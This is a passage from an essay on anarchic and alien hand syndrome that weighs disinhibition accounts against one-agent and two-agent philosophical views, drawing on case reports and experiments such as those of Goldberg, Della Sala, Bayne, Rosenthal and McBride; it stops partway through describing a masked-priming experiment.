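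*Alien limb syndrome* (Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe, 2020) describes a theory on which the parietal and premotor cortex prepare several actions at once, and these compete. Someone at a desk who sees a mug, a pen and a phone may prepare to reach for all three but pick up only the pen. Signals from the front of the frontal lobe and from structures deep in the brain favour the action that suits the person's purpose. If damage weakens those signals, the hand may reach for the mug instead, just because the mug is close and its handle points towards the hand.

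The brain can also stop a prepared movement without any decision to stop it. *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action* studied patients with small injuries to the supplementary motor area and to a neighbouring area involved in eye movements. It concludes that these areas automatically halt movements that something in view has begun to prepare but that the person does not intend to make. Small injuries are useful evidence because they show what goes wrong without an area, while a brain scan can show that the area is active during a task. On this account, a patient's hand may seize a doorknob because this automatic inhibition has failed, even if her willpower is intact.

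### Goldberg's two premotor systems

Goldberg (1985), in *Supplementary motor area structure and function*, proposed that each hemisphere has two systems for organising movement. The medial system, which includes the supplementary motor area, starts actions from internal needs and plans. It predicts what will happen next, so it can run a long, practised sequence smoothly. The lateral system, which includes the premotor cortex on the brain's outer surface, responds to objects and guides the hand using constant feedback, mostly from vision. Goldberg compared the medial system to a computer program compiled in advance, and the lateral system to one translated line by line as input arrives. Most actions use both systems. When you are thirsty and pick up a glass, the medial system starts the movement and the lateral system fits your fingers to the glass.

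Several findings support this division. Goldberg cites three patients whose surgeons had removed one supplementary motor area to treat epilepsy. Afterwards the patients hardly moved spontaneously, especially on the side opposite the surgery, but they moved when an examiner gave a strong command. One side of the face stayed still when they smiled spontaneously but moved when someone told them to smile. In *Simple learned movements*, Thaler, Chen and colleagues taught monkeys to raise an arm to get food. Monkeys without the supplementary motor area did this badly at their own pace, but much better when a tone paced them. Della Sala describes an experiment in which monkeys pressed buttons in a set order, either from memory or by following lights. The movements were identical, but cells in the supplementary motor area were more active when the monkeys worked from memory, and premotor cells were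 more active when they followed the lights.

A patient whom Pacherie mentions shows the same contrast in an anarchic hand. An examiner asked him to grip the examiner's fingers with his left hand. He then could not let go on his own, however hard he tried, but he let go at once when the examiner ordered him to.

These findings mostly concern how movements start. The disinhibition view also requires the medial system to hold the lateral system back, and Goldberg had less evidence for that. In one study he cites, about 7 per cent of the cells recorded in monkeys' supplementary motor areas fired less throughout a learned arm movement, as we would expect if they restrained the movement at other times. In another, monkeys with premotor damage had trouble learning to reach around a transparent barrier instead of straight at the food behind it. But the damage included both medial and lateral areas,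 and Goldberg acknowledges that it is unclear which mattered.

Goldberg and Della Sala disagree about how much damage it takes to make a hand alien. In Goldberg's model, each supplementary motor area sends signals to the motor cortex on both sides. If one area is lost, the other can still influence both hands through the corpus callosum. In an experiment that supports this, monkeys that had lost one supplementary motor area tended to make mirror-image movements in a task that required each hand to do something different. When the experimenter then cut the corpus callosum, they could do the task again, presumably because the remaining area no longer drove both hands. Goldberg suggested that a hand becomes alien when damage to both a supplementary motor area and the corpus callosum leaves the hand's motor cortex under the control of the lateral system alone.

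Della Sala thinks damage to the supplementary motor area is enough to cause an anarchic hand. He and his colleagues reviewed 39 detailed cases and found that most had damage to the inner wall of the frontal lobe opposite the anarchic hand, especially around this area. He concludes that such damage leaves the hand "at the mercy of external stimuli", which act through the premotor cortex. He rejects the idea that the cause is a broken connection between the hemispheres. If the right hemisphere had simply lost contact with planning areas in the left, right-handed people could have an anarchic left hand but never a right one, and some do have a right one. This shows that disconnection alone cannot explain every case, but it does not rule out Goldberg's combination, which could free either hand.

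The effects of surgery support Goldberg on this point. *Insights from the supplementary motor area syndrome* (Potgieser and colleagues, 2014) reviews what happens when surgeons remove one supplementary motor area. Some patients have no symptoms. Others move very little and stop speaking. They recover within weeks or months, but still have trouble alternating movements between their hands. If losing this area on one side were enough to release the opposite hand, we would expect grasping and groping to be prominent effects. The three epilepsy patients showed no automatic grasping either.

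Both versions also have trouble explaining why anarchic hands are so skilful. In Goldberg's scheme, the lateral system works slowly and in separate steps, so a hand controlled by it alone should be able to grasp things but perform longer routines clumsily. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual bottom-up and implicit top-down modulation of anarchic hand syndrome*, describe a woman, VR, who fits this prediction quite well. Bleeding after brain surgery had damaged almost all of her right supplementary motor area and part of her corpus callosum. Her left hand took food from her plate, went into the pocket of a doctor's white coat and seized whatever lay in front of her. "This left hand is stealing and this one is giving back," she said. But the hand did not compulsively use tools. Other patients' hands comb hair or undo buttons, which a lateral system of this kind could not manage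 alone. Perhaps these patients keep enough of the medial system to run a routine but not enough to stop it, though the theory itself does not predict this.

Wolpe and colleagues object that the supplementary motor area also contributes to movement sequences that the surroundings trigger, so the two systems are less separate than Goldberg supposed. Their own version of disinhibition starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or move the body to make it true. The brain gives more weight to signals with higher precision, the inverse of variance, and this weighting determines whether it revises the prediction or moves the body.

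Suppose seeing a mug makes your brain predict that your hand is around the handle, while sensations from your arm indicate that it is resting on the table. If the sensations are four times as precise as the prediction, they get four fifths of the weight, and the hand stays where it is. If the precisions are reversed, the hand moves to the mug. Wolpe and colleagues propose that signals from the supplementary motor area normally adjust the precision of such predictions, and that this precision can become far too high when damage interrupts those signals. The hand would then reach for the mug even if the patient did not want to pick it up.

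### Lhermitte's patients

The French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilization behaviour in 1983. Pacherie recounts how one of Lhermitte's patients found a pair of glasses in front of him and put them on. When a second and then a third pair appeared, he put those on too and ended up wearing all three. Someone who puts on glasses to see better has no use for a second pair, so the sight of each new pair seems to have been enough to start the action, whether or not it served any purpose.

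Other patients did more elaborate things. A woman of 52 noticed medical instruments in Lhermitte's surgery and picked up a syringe. Lhermitte took off his jacket and undid his trousers, and she bent down to give him an injection. Another patient heard that the flat he was visiting was a museum and began to comment on the pictures. He chose one from the floor, noticed a hammer and nails, and hung it on the wall. Della Sala and his colleagues had a patient who peeled and ate an apple lying on the desk during a test. He knew that he had just eaten and that the apple was probably the examiner's. When the examiner asked why he was eating it, he replied, "Because it is here."

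In Lhermitte's procedure, the doctor put an object in front of the patient and waited. Patients could reasonably have thought they were supposed to use it, and some said they had. *The origins of utilisation behaviour* (Shallice, Burgess and colleagues, 1989) describes a patient with damage low on the inner surface of both frontal lobes who used objects without this kind of prompting. The patient did so most often in the short gaps between tests, and more often during tests of listening and speaking than during tests of looking and moving. Shallice and colleagues called this the incidental form, as opposed to an induced form that appears only with Lhermitte's procedure. The incidental form is better evidence for the disinhibition view because nobody had invited the patient to do anything and the actions were most frequent when the hands and eyes were least busy.

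Even so, utilization behaviour does not show that complex actions can happen without an intention. The man in the "museum" presumably intended to hang the painting but had lost the ability to ignore a suggestion. His case supports the claim that surroundings can trigger long, orderly behaviour after frontal damage, but it leaves open whether anyone intends an anarchic hand's movements.

Della Sala proposes that damage to one supplementary motor area produces an anarchic hand, and damage to both produces utilization behaviour. The man who ate the apple had damage on both sides. Della Sala adds that an intact medial system on one side might explain why only patients with an anarchic hand feel that its actions conflict with their will.

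The evidence fits this proposal only loosely. From six cases, Lhermitte concluded that frontal damage on one or both sides could cause utilization behaviour, and that the critical area was the underside of the frontal lobes. Both patients in his later study, *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes* (1986), had damage on only one side. Conversely, Mark cites several reports of alien hand on both sides, and Moro and colleagues mention a patient with two anarchic hands and a degenerative brain disease. Such patients would be hard to explain if damage to both sides always turned an anarchic hand into utilization behaviour. The location of the damage within the frontal lobe probably matters as well as whether it affects one side or both.

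### How released movements could collide

Frontal damage may explain a hand that grabs things, but intermanual conflict also occurs in patients with intact frontal lobes and a damaged corpus callosum. Supporters of the disinhibition view attribute these cases to a different failure of inhibition. Parkin blamed a failure to inhibit the hemisphere that is not leading the task, as did Feinberg and colleagues, whose account Moro and colleagues summarise. That hemisphere can then release movements that may conflict with those of the other hemisphere.

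Research on a different disorder suggests that the brain needs to suppress one hand while it plans a movement of the other. Coulthard, Rudd and Husain (2008), in *Motor neglect associated with loss of action inhibition*, studied stroke patients who underused their left hand for reasons other than weakness or numbness. They showed the patients images that prime a movement without being noticed. When the patients planned to move the left hand, irrelevant plans for the right hand intruded and delayed the movement. This supports the general idea but not the whole explanation, because the strokes had damaged other parts of the brain and caused a delay rather than a struggle between the hands.

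"Disinhibition" also means something different in callosal cases. Frontal damage is supposed to remove inhibition of responses to objects, whereas callosal damage is supposed to release a whole hemisphere, which can do far more than grasp. Since a released hemisphere might still be an agent, supporters of the disinhibition view need to show that its movements look like routines rather than the pursuit of a plan.

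### Why would a released hand undo things?

This view has the most trouble explaining why one hand undoes what the other is doing. VR was once pulling up her trousers with her right hand while her left hand pulled them down. Della Sala mentions a patient of Parkin's who had trouble choosing a television channel because whenever the right hand selected one, the left hand pressed another button. Trousers can go up or down, so if they alone triggered the left hand's movement, it should help about as often as it hinders. Reliable hindering looks more like opposition to a plan, since whatever controls the left hand would seem to need some understanding of what the right hand is doing.

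Tanaka and colleagues (1996), in *Diagonistic dyspraxia*, make this problem worse but also provide the best reply. They studied three patients with callosal damage who did not grasp compulsively at objects. Voluntary movement of the right hand set off the unwanted movements of the left, so objects alone cannot explain them. Besides opposing the right hand, the left sometimes did something irrelevant or failed to move when a task needed both hands. Sometimes it made the same movement as the right hand, and occasionally it moved first. A hemisphere that becomes active whenever the other one acts, without proper coordination between them, might well produce all these behaviors, whereas an opponent would have little reason to.

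Tanaka and colleagues compared these patients with five others who had callosal strokes but no such movements. The groups differed in damage near the back of the corpus callosum, where fibres connect the upper parts of the two parietal lobes. These regions help to select movements based on what a person sees and feels. Tanaka and colleagues suggested that the right parietal region becomes disconnected from the left, which normally leads in voluntary movement. The left hand's movements would then be selected without the left region's guidance, and would not require a separate wish to oppose the right hand.

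This explanation also fits the patient with agonistic dyspraxia, who would carry out commands with the wrong hand. According to *A New Sign of Callosal Disconnection Syndrome*, this happened with either hand, and she was not confusing left with right. The unwanted movement was automatic, but it did not oppose any other action.

This variety does not explain why undoing features so often in case reports. Selective reporting may partly explain it, since doctors are more likely to remember a hand that shuts a book than one that fidgets. Supporters of the disinhibition view can also point out that acting on an object changes which action the sight of it prompts next. Once the right hand has opened a drawer, the most familiar thing to do with the drawer is to close it. Many household objects have two states, with a practised action leading from each to the other. A hand that only responded to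 the current state would often undo what the other hand had just done. This could explain the construction worker's trouble with the sliding door.

A case described by Hirayama, Tachibana and colleagues (2008) in *Simultaneously Cooperative, but Serially Antagonistic* supports this reply. The patient had Marchiafava-Bignami disease, a rare condition that had damaged much of his corpus callosum. When he was told to do something with both hands, the right hand started and the left hand helped. Once they had finished, the left hand began to undo the result and the right hand helped. Then the hands repeated the original action, and the cycle went on until someone restrained him. This happened only with some two-handed actions, and only when he was obeying an order or imitating someone, not when he acted on his own initiative.

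This would be odd behaviour for two agents who disagreed. The one that objected to the action would first have helped to complete it, and the other would then have helped to reverse it. Schechter's suggestion that each hemisphere can move both hands might explain the cooperation, but not why the conflict began only after the action was complete. Two routines, each triggered by the result of the other, would explain the timing better. Hirayama and colleagues suggest that surviving callosal fibres kept the hands coordinated while damage to other fibres let the hemispheres conflict. They do not say whether that conflict is between intentions or between routines.

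Other cases fit the reply less well. VR's left hand pulled her trousers down while the right was still pulling them up, so it had no finished result to respond to. Perhaps taking hold of the trousers prepared both movements, and her brain failed to suppress either. The woman whose hands chose different blouses is harder to explain. Her left hand could have been running a dressing routine that includes removing whatever is in the way. But if a routine can choose an item, pursue a result through several steps and clear away obstacles, it begins to resemble an intention, and the dispute with the two-agent view becomes partly about words.

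The disinhibition view remains a real alternative only if it limits what a released routine can do. As with the unbuttoned shirt, the test is whether the hand finds new means when the usual ones fail. If someone covered the buttons on the television, the left hand might keep jabbing at the cover, but on this view it should not reach behind the set and unplug it.

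## One-agent views: unwilled movement or unconscious will

Even if a hand's movements form a long, goal-directed routine, it remains open whether anybody wills them. When the hand undoes a button, someone who thinks the patient is the only agent in the body can say either that nobody wills it or that the patient wills it unconsciously. A patient who protests that she didn't mean to do it is right on the first view, but mistaken about her own will on the second.

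### What makes a movement someone's action

A widely held view is that something you do is your action if you did it intentionally under some description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. You didn't mean to alert him, but alerting him was still your action because you turned on the light intentionally. Mrs GP's left hand grabbed her brother's ice cream, and there seems to be no description under which she did this intentionally. She did not mean to move her arm, reach across the table, take the ice cream or embarrass herself. By this standard the grab was not her action, unless she had an intention she was unaware of.

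Her disowning it does not settle the matter, because people also disown motives that plainly move them. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that we can disown any of the desires and beliefs that cause an action, so their causing it is not enough to make us participants in it. Alfred Mele replied that someone who acts on a disowned motive does take part, but defectively. If a man snaps at a friend out of a resentment he is ashamed of, he is still the one who snapped. But he knows what he did and feels that he did it, whereas Mrs GP felt that she had done nothing.

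### The hand and the doughnut

Bayne uses the neutral term "goal representations" for the states that start and guide the hand's movements, and asks whether they are conscious and whether they are volitions. He thinks they are probably not conscious. When you pick up a glass, you attend to the glass, but you also have a background sense of picking it up. But patients seem to learn what an anarchic hand is doing as they would learn what another person is doing, by perceiving it and drawing conclusions.

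If goal representations are volitions, they are unconscious ones. Bayne denies that they are volitions, because he thinks volition takes more than starting and guiding a movement. The hand responds to a cup or a steering wheel regardless of what the patient believes and intends. She knows the tea is too hot to drink, but the hand lifts it to her lips anyway. He compares such movements to those that researchers can produce by stimulating the motor cortex directly, which have a cause external to the patient.

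However, a movement can have an outside trigger and still be intentional. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) describes a driver, Filomena, who presses the accelerator when a traffic light turns green. He and Thomas Nadelhoffer asked 202 people about her, and more than 96 per cent agreed that she pressed it intentionally. The green light triggers Filomena's movement much as the cup triggers the patient's. The difference is that Filomena would presumably keep her foot off the pedal if a child were still crossing.

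Bayne makes a similar point by comparing the patient with someone who is weak-willed. A man who has resolved to avoid sugar reaches for a doughnut at an office party. Like the patient, he sees something and his hand goes to it against his resolution. But he experiences the reaching as coming from himself, which is why he feels guilty. He can also stop if he has a strong enough reason, such as learning that the doughnut is poisoned, that he can win a million dollars by resisting it, or that a box of tastier ones is about to arrive. Bayne thinks none of this would affect an anarchic hand. The patient would have to restrain it, for instance by sitting on it.

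He makes this claim about stakes only "to the best of my knowledge", and he cites no experiment testing it. The claim is plausible, since a patient who could stop the hand by thinking of the danger would surely do so when the hand lifted scalding tea. But words can sometimes affect the hand. One patient could not loosen its grip by trying, until an examiner's order released it. Nobody seems to know whether a warning or a bribe could work too.

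Even if the claim is true, it may show only that the patient has lost the ability to stop a movement. Suppose the man at the party became unable to stop his movements just after he began to reach. News of the poison would no longer stop him, but he would still have started the reach himself. So insensitivity to stakes is better evidence about who controls a movement once it has begun than about who started it.

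### Why volition might have to be conscious

Bayne also offers a general argument against unconscious volition. Its premises are that volition belongs to the personal level, that whatever belongs to the personal level must be able to contribute to "central coordinating agency", and that only conscious representations can contribute to it. If all three are true, there can be no unconscious volitions, in patients or in anyone else.

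Bayne takes it as self-evident that volition belongs to the personal level, as he thinks perception does. He separates the personal from the subpersonal using the idea of "central coordinating agency", a term from the philosopher Ian Phillips. A state contributes directly to this agency when it comes into rational contact with the person's judgements, intentions and desires. Bayne uses this idea because the other standard way of drawing the distinction appeals to consciousness, and so would assume what he wants to prove.

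Bayne's remaining premise is that only conscious representations can play this role, and he supports it with evidence from perception. Something you see without being conscious of it can speed up or slow down your thinking, but you cannot weigh it against your other reasons until you become conscious of it. In *Free will without consciousness?*, Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues (2022) review a growing number of studies that report unconscious effects on decisions, and acknowledge the limits of the methods. Bayne can accept such effects, because a state can influence a decision without being something the person reasons with. His step from perception to volition is less secure. Even if you must be conscious of the tea's heat to take it into account, it does not follow that the state that then moves your arm must be conscious too.

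Everyday actions that people hardly notice, such as pacing around a room while lost in thought, look like counterexamples. Bayne replies that the person pacing is dimly aware of it, and that the pacing depends on what the person knows, since it would stop at the sight of a venomous snake in the corner. Similarly, he says that a skilled performer may be unaware of each finger movement but knows, without having to watch, what he is doing overall, whereas an anarchic hand patient lacks that knowledge.

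Absent-minded mistakes, like that of Della Sala's Saturday driver, are harder to classify. In Bayne's example, a father thinking about work parks his car and leaves his small son asleep in the back, where the boy dies of the heat. The father intended to look after his son, but this intention didn't affect what he did. Bayne nevertheless finds nothing anarchic in his behaviour, because he was aware of parking and of walking to his office. The father didn't think of his son when he needed to, whereas the patient with the tea has the right thought in time but it doesn't affect what the hand does.

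In *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, Rigato (2019) ranks kinds of behaviour by how involved the agent is. She puts absent-minded acts and anarchic hand movements at the bottom and calls them "zombie-like". In both, something in the surroundings or the brain produces behaviour without any intention in between. Utilization behaviour ranks one step higher because patients are aware of what they do and endorse it, although Rigato thinks the brain damage has implanted the intention.

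Rigato admits that this ranking is more contentious for absent-minded acts, which tend to suit the person's habits. You may drop your keys into the wrong pocket of your bag and forget about it, but you are unlikely to flush them down the toilet. This suggests that a movement can reflect what a person knows and wants even when they are unaware of making it, and defenders of unconscious will can use this to support their view.

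### The case for unconscious will

According to Rosenthal (2008), a volition causes the movement it does because of its content, meaning what it is a volition to do. A volition to open a door tends to make you open the door, and it would have the same content if you were not conscious of it. An action is intentional when a volition to perform it causes it, so unconscious volitions can produce intentional actions. Introspection is a poor guide here, though it may suggest otherwise, because we cannot introspect states that are not conscious.

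Rosenthal gives a similar account of rationality, in which the thought that it is raining combines with the desire to stay dry because of what the two states are about, whether or not either is conscious. If that is right, an unconscious volition could be connected with a person's beliefs and desires in the way Bayne requires.

Bayne and Rosenthal interpret the results of a task used by the psychologist Larry Jacoby differently. People see a word, such as "reason", and must then complete "rea–" with any other word. They mostly succeed if they saw the first word clearly, but tend to repeat it if it appeared too briefly for them to notice. This fits Bayne's view, since the unnoticed word affects the answer but people cannot use it to carry out their intention. Rosenthal replies that they were told to avoid a word they had seen, and as far as they knew they had not seen one. The experiment shows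 that they needed to see the word consciously, not that their volition to write an answer had to be conscious.

He also has an explanation for why reasoning so often involves conscious states. On his theory, a state is conscious when the person has a further thought about being in that state, and did not reach that thought through self-observation or conscious inference. Flexible thinking probably tends to produce such thoughts, so consciousness would accompany reasoning without making it possible. This seriously challenges Bayne's premise, because Bayne's evidence is mainly that reasoning and consciousness go together. Bayne answers that the theory is a scientific proposal, and that its most scientific versions describe relations between subpersonal states. He argues that such relations do not directly imply that a person can have unconscious volitions. But this answer does not explain why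 reasoning requires consciousness.

Rosenthal takes his direct evidence from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. In the 1980s, Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wished and to note when they first felt the urge or decision to move. A build-up of electrical activity at the scalp, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported becoming aware of the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Rosenthal identifies the readiness potential with a volition that starts the movement and becomes conscious later.

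Mele, in *Free Will and Science*, accepts that there are unconscious intentions but doubts that Libet found any. In another study, people pressed a button as fast as they could after a signal, and their muscles became active after 231 milliseconds on average. An intention to move now seems to take effect in less time than that, so 550 milliseconds before movement is too early for it. Libet's equipment also stored brain activity only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the same build-up occurred without a movement. Bayne adds that the readiness potential may be partly an artefact of lining up recordings by the moment of movement. In any case, the volitions that Rosenthal finds in these experiments become conscious before the wrist moves, whereas an anarchic hand patient never experiences willing the movement.

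Mele's own examples are more ordinary, such as experienced drivers who flip the indicator before a turn, perhaps without being conscious of any intention to do so. Whether such actions need an intention to trigger them is disputed. Herdova (2024), in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, argues that intentions to act at once trigger fewer intentional actions than Mele supposes. The driver is also a poor model for the patient, because signalling serves the driver's plan to turn. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Mele's 2009 book *Effective Intentions* points out that his account of unconscious intentions does not require a hidden agency at odds with consciousness. A patient who unconsciously wills her hand to unbutton a shirt while consciously trying to button it would be at odds with herself in that way.

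The closest parallel in healthy people is facilitated communication, which Mele discusses in the 2018 article. A facilitator held the hand of someone with autism or cerebral palsy at a keyboard, and was supposed to support it without influencing the choice of keys. People who had never been able to communicate seemed to type whole sentences. The facilitators were in fact controlling the typing without realising it. They made long, meaningful sequences of movements and attributed them to the person whose hand they held.

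This case is awkward for Bayne because composing a sentence that suits the occasion draws on what the facilitator knows and believes, so it is hard to regard the typing as a subpersonal routine. He could say that the facilitators were faintly aware of pressing the keys, but their sincere denials count against that. Still, the parallel with the anarchic hand is incomplete. The facilitators did not know that they were acting against their intention not to influence the typing, and they could have let go at any time. By contrast, someone who watches her own hand unbutton her shirt knows about the conflict and still cannot end it.

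### Actions without an agent

In 2003 the philosophers Johannes Roessler and Naomi Eilan published a collection of essays on how we know that an action is our own. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Agency and Self-Awareness*, describes a disagreement between two contributors, the psychologist Anthony Marcel and the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Marcel, whom Mele cites as an ally on unconscious intentions, starts from the fact that the brain plans a movement relative to the body. The plan therefore represents the movement as starting from the person, and implicit awareness of this makes the action feel like one's own. He suggests that an anarchic hand patient has the plan but lacks the awareness.

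Peacocke objects that a plan to unbutton a shirt must also use body-centred space, yet the patient disowns the unbuttoning. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this objection does not work against Marcel if the patient can have the plan without being aware of it. But Peacocke also points out that purely mental actions, such as deliberately picturing your grandmother, involve no plan for moving through space, so Marcel's account cannot explain why they feel like our own.

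On Peacocke's account, you know that you are acting partly because you are aware, from the inside, of trying to do something. *Mental action and self-awareness* (2009) distinguishes this awareness from perceiving your actions, since you can have it without perceiving them. The anarchic hand patient, by contrast, perceives the movement without being aware of trying to make it. Peacocke also denies that goal-directed behaviour always comes from somebody's trying, so the hand could unbutton the shirt without anybody trying to. Bayne quotes his phrase for this, "actions without an agent", and suspects that clinicians have something similar in mind when they attribute the behaviour to "the hand".

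A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of how Peacocke can then explain why the movement has a goal. One answer comes from the disinhibition view, on which the goal of a learned routine comes from the patient's past actions and she need not be trying to achieve it now. Della Sala and Bayne can therefore both be right, since Della Sala explains how the movement comes about and Bayne denies that it is anyone's willed action. Combining their views works less well when the hand chooses a blouse, because past practice does not explain the choice.

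### Whose intentions does the movement fail to fit?

Bayne's argument depends on the claim that the hand's movements do not fit the agent's beliefs and intentions. But we know about those beliefs and intentions mainly from what the patient says. After damage to the corpus callosum, which Bayne lists among the causes of the condition, the patient's words may reveal only what is in the left hemisphere. If Schechter is right that each hemisphere can make decisions for itself, the choice of a second blouse might fit the right hemisphere's intentions even if it plays no part in the speaker's reasoning.

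Bayne's premises do not rule this out. They imply only that a second agent's volitions would have to be conscious and connected with that agent's other states. The patient could be unaware of these volitions even if they were conscious, just as you can be unaware of your neighbour's conscious decisions. Bayne observes that patients are aware of the hand's actions much as they would be aware of another person's. He takes this as a sign that the movements involve no conscious volition, but we would expect the same if a second agent were making them.

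Some of his examples do count against a second agent. A right hemisphere that lifted scalding tea would burn a mouth it shares with the left, and it should be able to feel that the cup is hot, since it receives sensations from the left hand. Steering into oncoming traffic would be just as bad for both. An object-triggered routine explains these cases more simply than a reckless or confused second agent does. The move at draughts and the second blouse are different, because neither would harm whoever chose it and both conflict only with what the speaking patient wants.

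The claim that objects trigger the hand's movements is also weaker for callosal patients. In Tanaka and colleagues' three patients, voluntary movement of the other hand triggered them. The title character of the film *Dr Strangelove* has to fight off his own hand. Bayne warns that he is a misleading model of the condition, because no tool triggers his hand's movements. Yet the left hand of Goldstein's patient, who had callosal damage, seized her by the throat.

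Experimenters could adapt the poisoned doughnut to test for a second agent in patients whose hemispheres no longer share what they see. They would put a doughnut within reach of the left hand and show a picture warning of poison on only one side of the patient's visual field. If the hand did not take the doughnut when the warning reached the right hemisphere, but took it when the warning reached the left, the movement would be sensitive to stakes after all, though not to anything the speaking patient knew. This would not prove that the right hemisphere had an intention, because a frightening picture might simply suppress movement. The experimenters would therefore also need to try a promised reward. If neither hemisphere's knowledge affected the movement, Bayne's claim would hold for both, and there would be much less reason to believe in a second agent.

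Schechter's argument does not extend to patients whose only damage is to one frontal lobe, so in those cases the main rival to Bayne's view is that the patient wills the movements unconsciously. Defenders of this view have to explain why she would keep willing a movement when she can see what her hand is doing and has every reason to stop.

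## Whether the hand reacts to objects or pursues ends

A thirsty person will lift a bowl that covers the only cup in the room, open a cupboard if the cup is in there, and look for another cup if told that this one has had bleach in it. A hand that reached for cups only because seeing one triggered a learned movement would do none of this. We can therefore test whether an alien hand pursues an end. Several experiments bear on this question, but most involved patients whose hands grasp things, and few involved patients whose hands oppose each other.

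### What would count as pursuing an end

A hand that pursues an end should find new means when the usual ones fail. Small corrections, such as following a cup as it slides across a tray, aren't evidence of this, because routine actions include them too. A test needs an obstacle that the hand hasn't practiced overcoming. Unscrewing a jar may be part of a familiar routine, but lifting away a bowl that an examiner has just put over a cup probably isn't.

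If the hand pursues ends, it should also keep seeking the object once it is gone, for instance by opening the drawer where the examiner put the cup. Continuing the same movement, such as stirring after someone has taken the cup away, is not enough, because people with frontal damage often repeat a movement after the occasion for it has passed, which neurologists call perseveration.

Finally, if the hand pursues ends, it should respond to stakes and to new information. Bayne thinks that neither poison nor a million dollars would make any difference to an anarchic hand. Testing this requires a danger or reward that the patient can understand but that doesn't change how the object looks. Pulling back from a flame shows very little, since a simple reflex can cause it.

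Passing these tests would show that the movement serves an end, but not whose end it is. Either the patient, unconsciously, or a second agent might will the movement. If the hand failed the tests, we would have no reason to believe in a second agent, though we could not quite rule one out, because an agent can be impulsive or unintelligent.

Most researchers have looked instead for signs that objects trigger routine movements. If a hand's errors depend on which way a handle points or which object is nearest, that suggests the object is setting off the movement. These features affect everyone's movements to some extent, so the useful comparison is with the patient's other hand or with healthy people.

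### Cups, distractors and coffee

Riddoch, Edwards and colleagues, in *Visual affordances direct action*, tested a woman known as ES, who had a degenerative disease of the corticobasal type and trouble with both hands. She had to respond to objects on the left with her left hand and to objects on the right with her right. When she responded by reaching for the object, she sometimes used the wrong hand. Her errors depended on how familiar the object was and on whether its handle was on the side of the hand that moved. When the researchers told her to use her right hand to take a cup whose handle pointed left, her left hand often took it instead.

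ES made fewer of these wrong-hand errors when she had to point at the cups, or when she responded to small lights instead of cups. The pointing result is hard to explain if the wrong hand moved because some agent wanted the cup, since that agent could have grabbed it in either task. It is easier to explain if preparing to grasp made her more likely to react to the cup's handle. Her case also fits poorly with the idea of a second agent in one hemisphere, because either hand could intrude.

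The pointing errors depended instead on whether ES knew in advance which hand she would need and where the target would be. This uncertainty mainly affected her left hand, whereas familiarity mainly affected her right. So handles do not explain all her errors, and the two hands may have failed for partly different reasons.

Kritikos, Breen and Mattingley (2005), in *Anarchic hand syndrome*, compared a patient whose left hand was anarchic with a matched control. In one experiment, the participants pressed a series of buttons, and the cue for the next button appeared either before the hand started moving or only afterwards. The patient's left hand was impaired only when the cue came late and he had to start the movement without an outside prompt. In another experiment, the participants moved to a target that appeared alone or with a distractor. The distractor delayed everyone's movements but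 disrupted the anarchic hand most.

A third experiment compared moving one hand with moving both hands in mirror image. When both moved, the patient's good right hand was slower to start than when it moved alone, while the anarchic left hand was quicker. The hands were therefore not working independently, even though the patient experienced one of them as out of control. Schechter could reply that this coupling happens after intentions are formed, in which case it isn't evidence of how many agents there are.

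In these experiments, Kritikos and colleagues measured movements that the patient was trying to make. The results show that the anarchic hand depends heavily on outside cues when he uses it deliberately, but we have to infer that the same dependence explains its unwanted movements.

Buxbaum, Giovannetti and colleagues (2005), in *Reduced endogenous control in alien hand syndrome*, studied unwanted actions more directly. They asked a patient with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobe to make coffee at a table that also held objects the task did not require. Ordinary slips often relate to the plan, as when someone making tea reaches for the coffee jar. The alien hand's errors instead depended strongly on outside factors, such as how close an object was to the hand, and not on whether the object was related in meaning to the one the patient needed. The alien hand also repeated actions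 often, and the other hand made fewer errors.

When the patient had to do a second task at the same time, the affected hand repeated itself more and made more errors driven by outside stimuli. The other hand's performance declined much less. If distracting the patient gave a second agent more freedom, as a defender of that view might argue, we would expect the hand to use that freedom for something rather than do more of what it was already doing.

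The repetition may also explain why such a hand looks purposeful. If it combines fragments of familiar actions and directs them at whatever is nearest, it might lift a spoon, stir, put the spoon down and lift it again. Each fragment has a goal, so an observer can easily read a plan into the series. Still, the coffee experiment shows only that the errors did not follow the patient's plan, and a second agent with its own plan would have no reason to follow the patient's either. The evidence against a second agent is the repetition and the influence of an object's nearness, neither of which looks like the pursuit of an end.

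### An object's pull and the missing brake

*Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* provides the most detailed measurements. In it, the psychologist Jennifer McBride and colleagues describe SA, a 72-year-old woman with corticobasal syndrome whose right hand grasped any object that came close to it. She insisted that she was not willing this, and she could not stop it by trying. Her hands did not oppose each other.

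SA held a pressure-sensitive cuff in each hand and looked at pictures of household objects. She had to squeeze with her left hand if the object belonged in a kitchen, like a saucepan, and with her right if it belonged in a toolbox, like a saw. The handle sometimes pointed towards the hand she had to use and sometimes towards the other, but its direction was irrelevant to the task. The affordance effect is the extra time a person takes to respond when the handle points towards the other hand. For SA's alien hand it was 76 milliseconds, much more than for her other hand. It averaged 14 milliseconds in healthy older people and 16 in young people.

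Slowness alone does not seem to explain the larger effect in SA's alien hand, which took about 1,090 milliseconds to respond. The effect was about 7 per cent of that hand's response time, compared with about 2 per cent for the older people. When McBride and colleagues compared responses of similar speed from SA's two hands, the alien hand still showed the larger effect.

The second experiment tested whether SA's brain suppressed movements it had begun to prepare without her knowledge. An arrow pointing left or right flashed for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for her to identify reliably, and random lines then covered it. A second, visible arrow told her which hand to squeeze with. If the visible arrow follows quickly, people respond faster when the hidden arrow pointed the same way. After a longer delay, a matching hidden arrow normally slows them down instead. The usual explanation is that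 the brain has by then suppressed the movement it prepared in response to the hidden arrow, so that movement takes longer to start.

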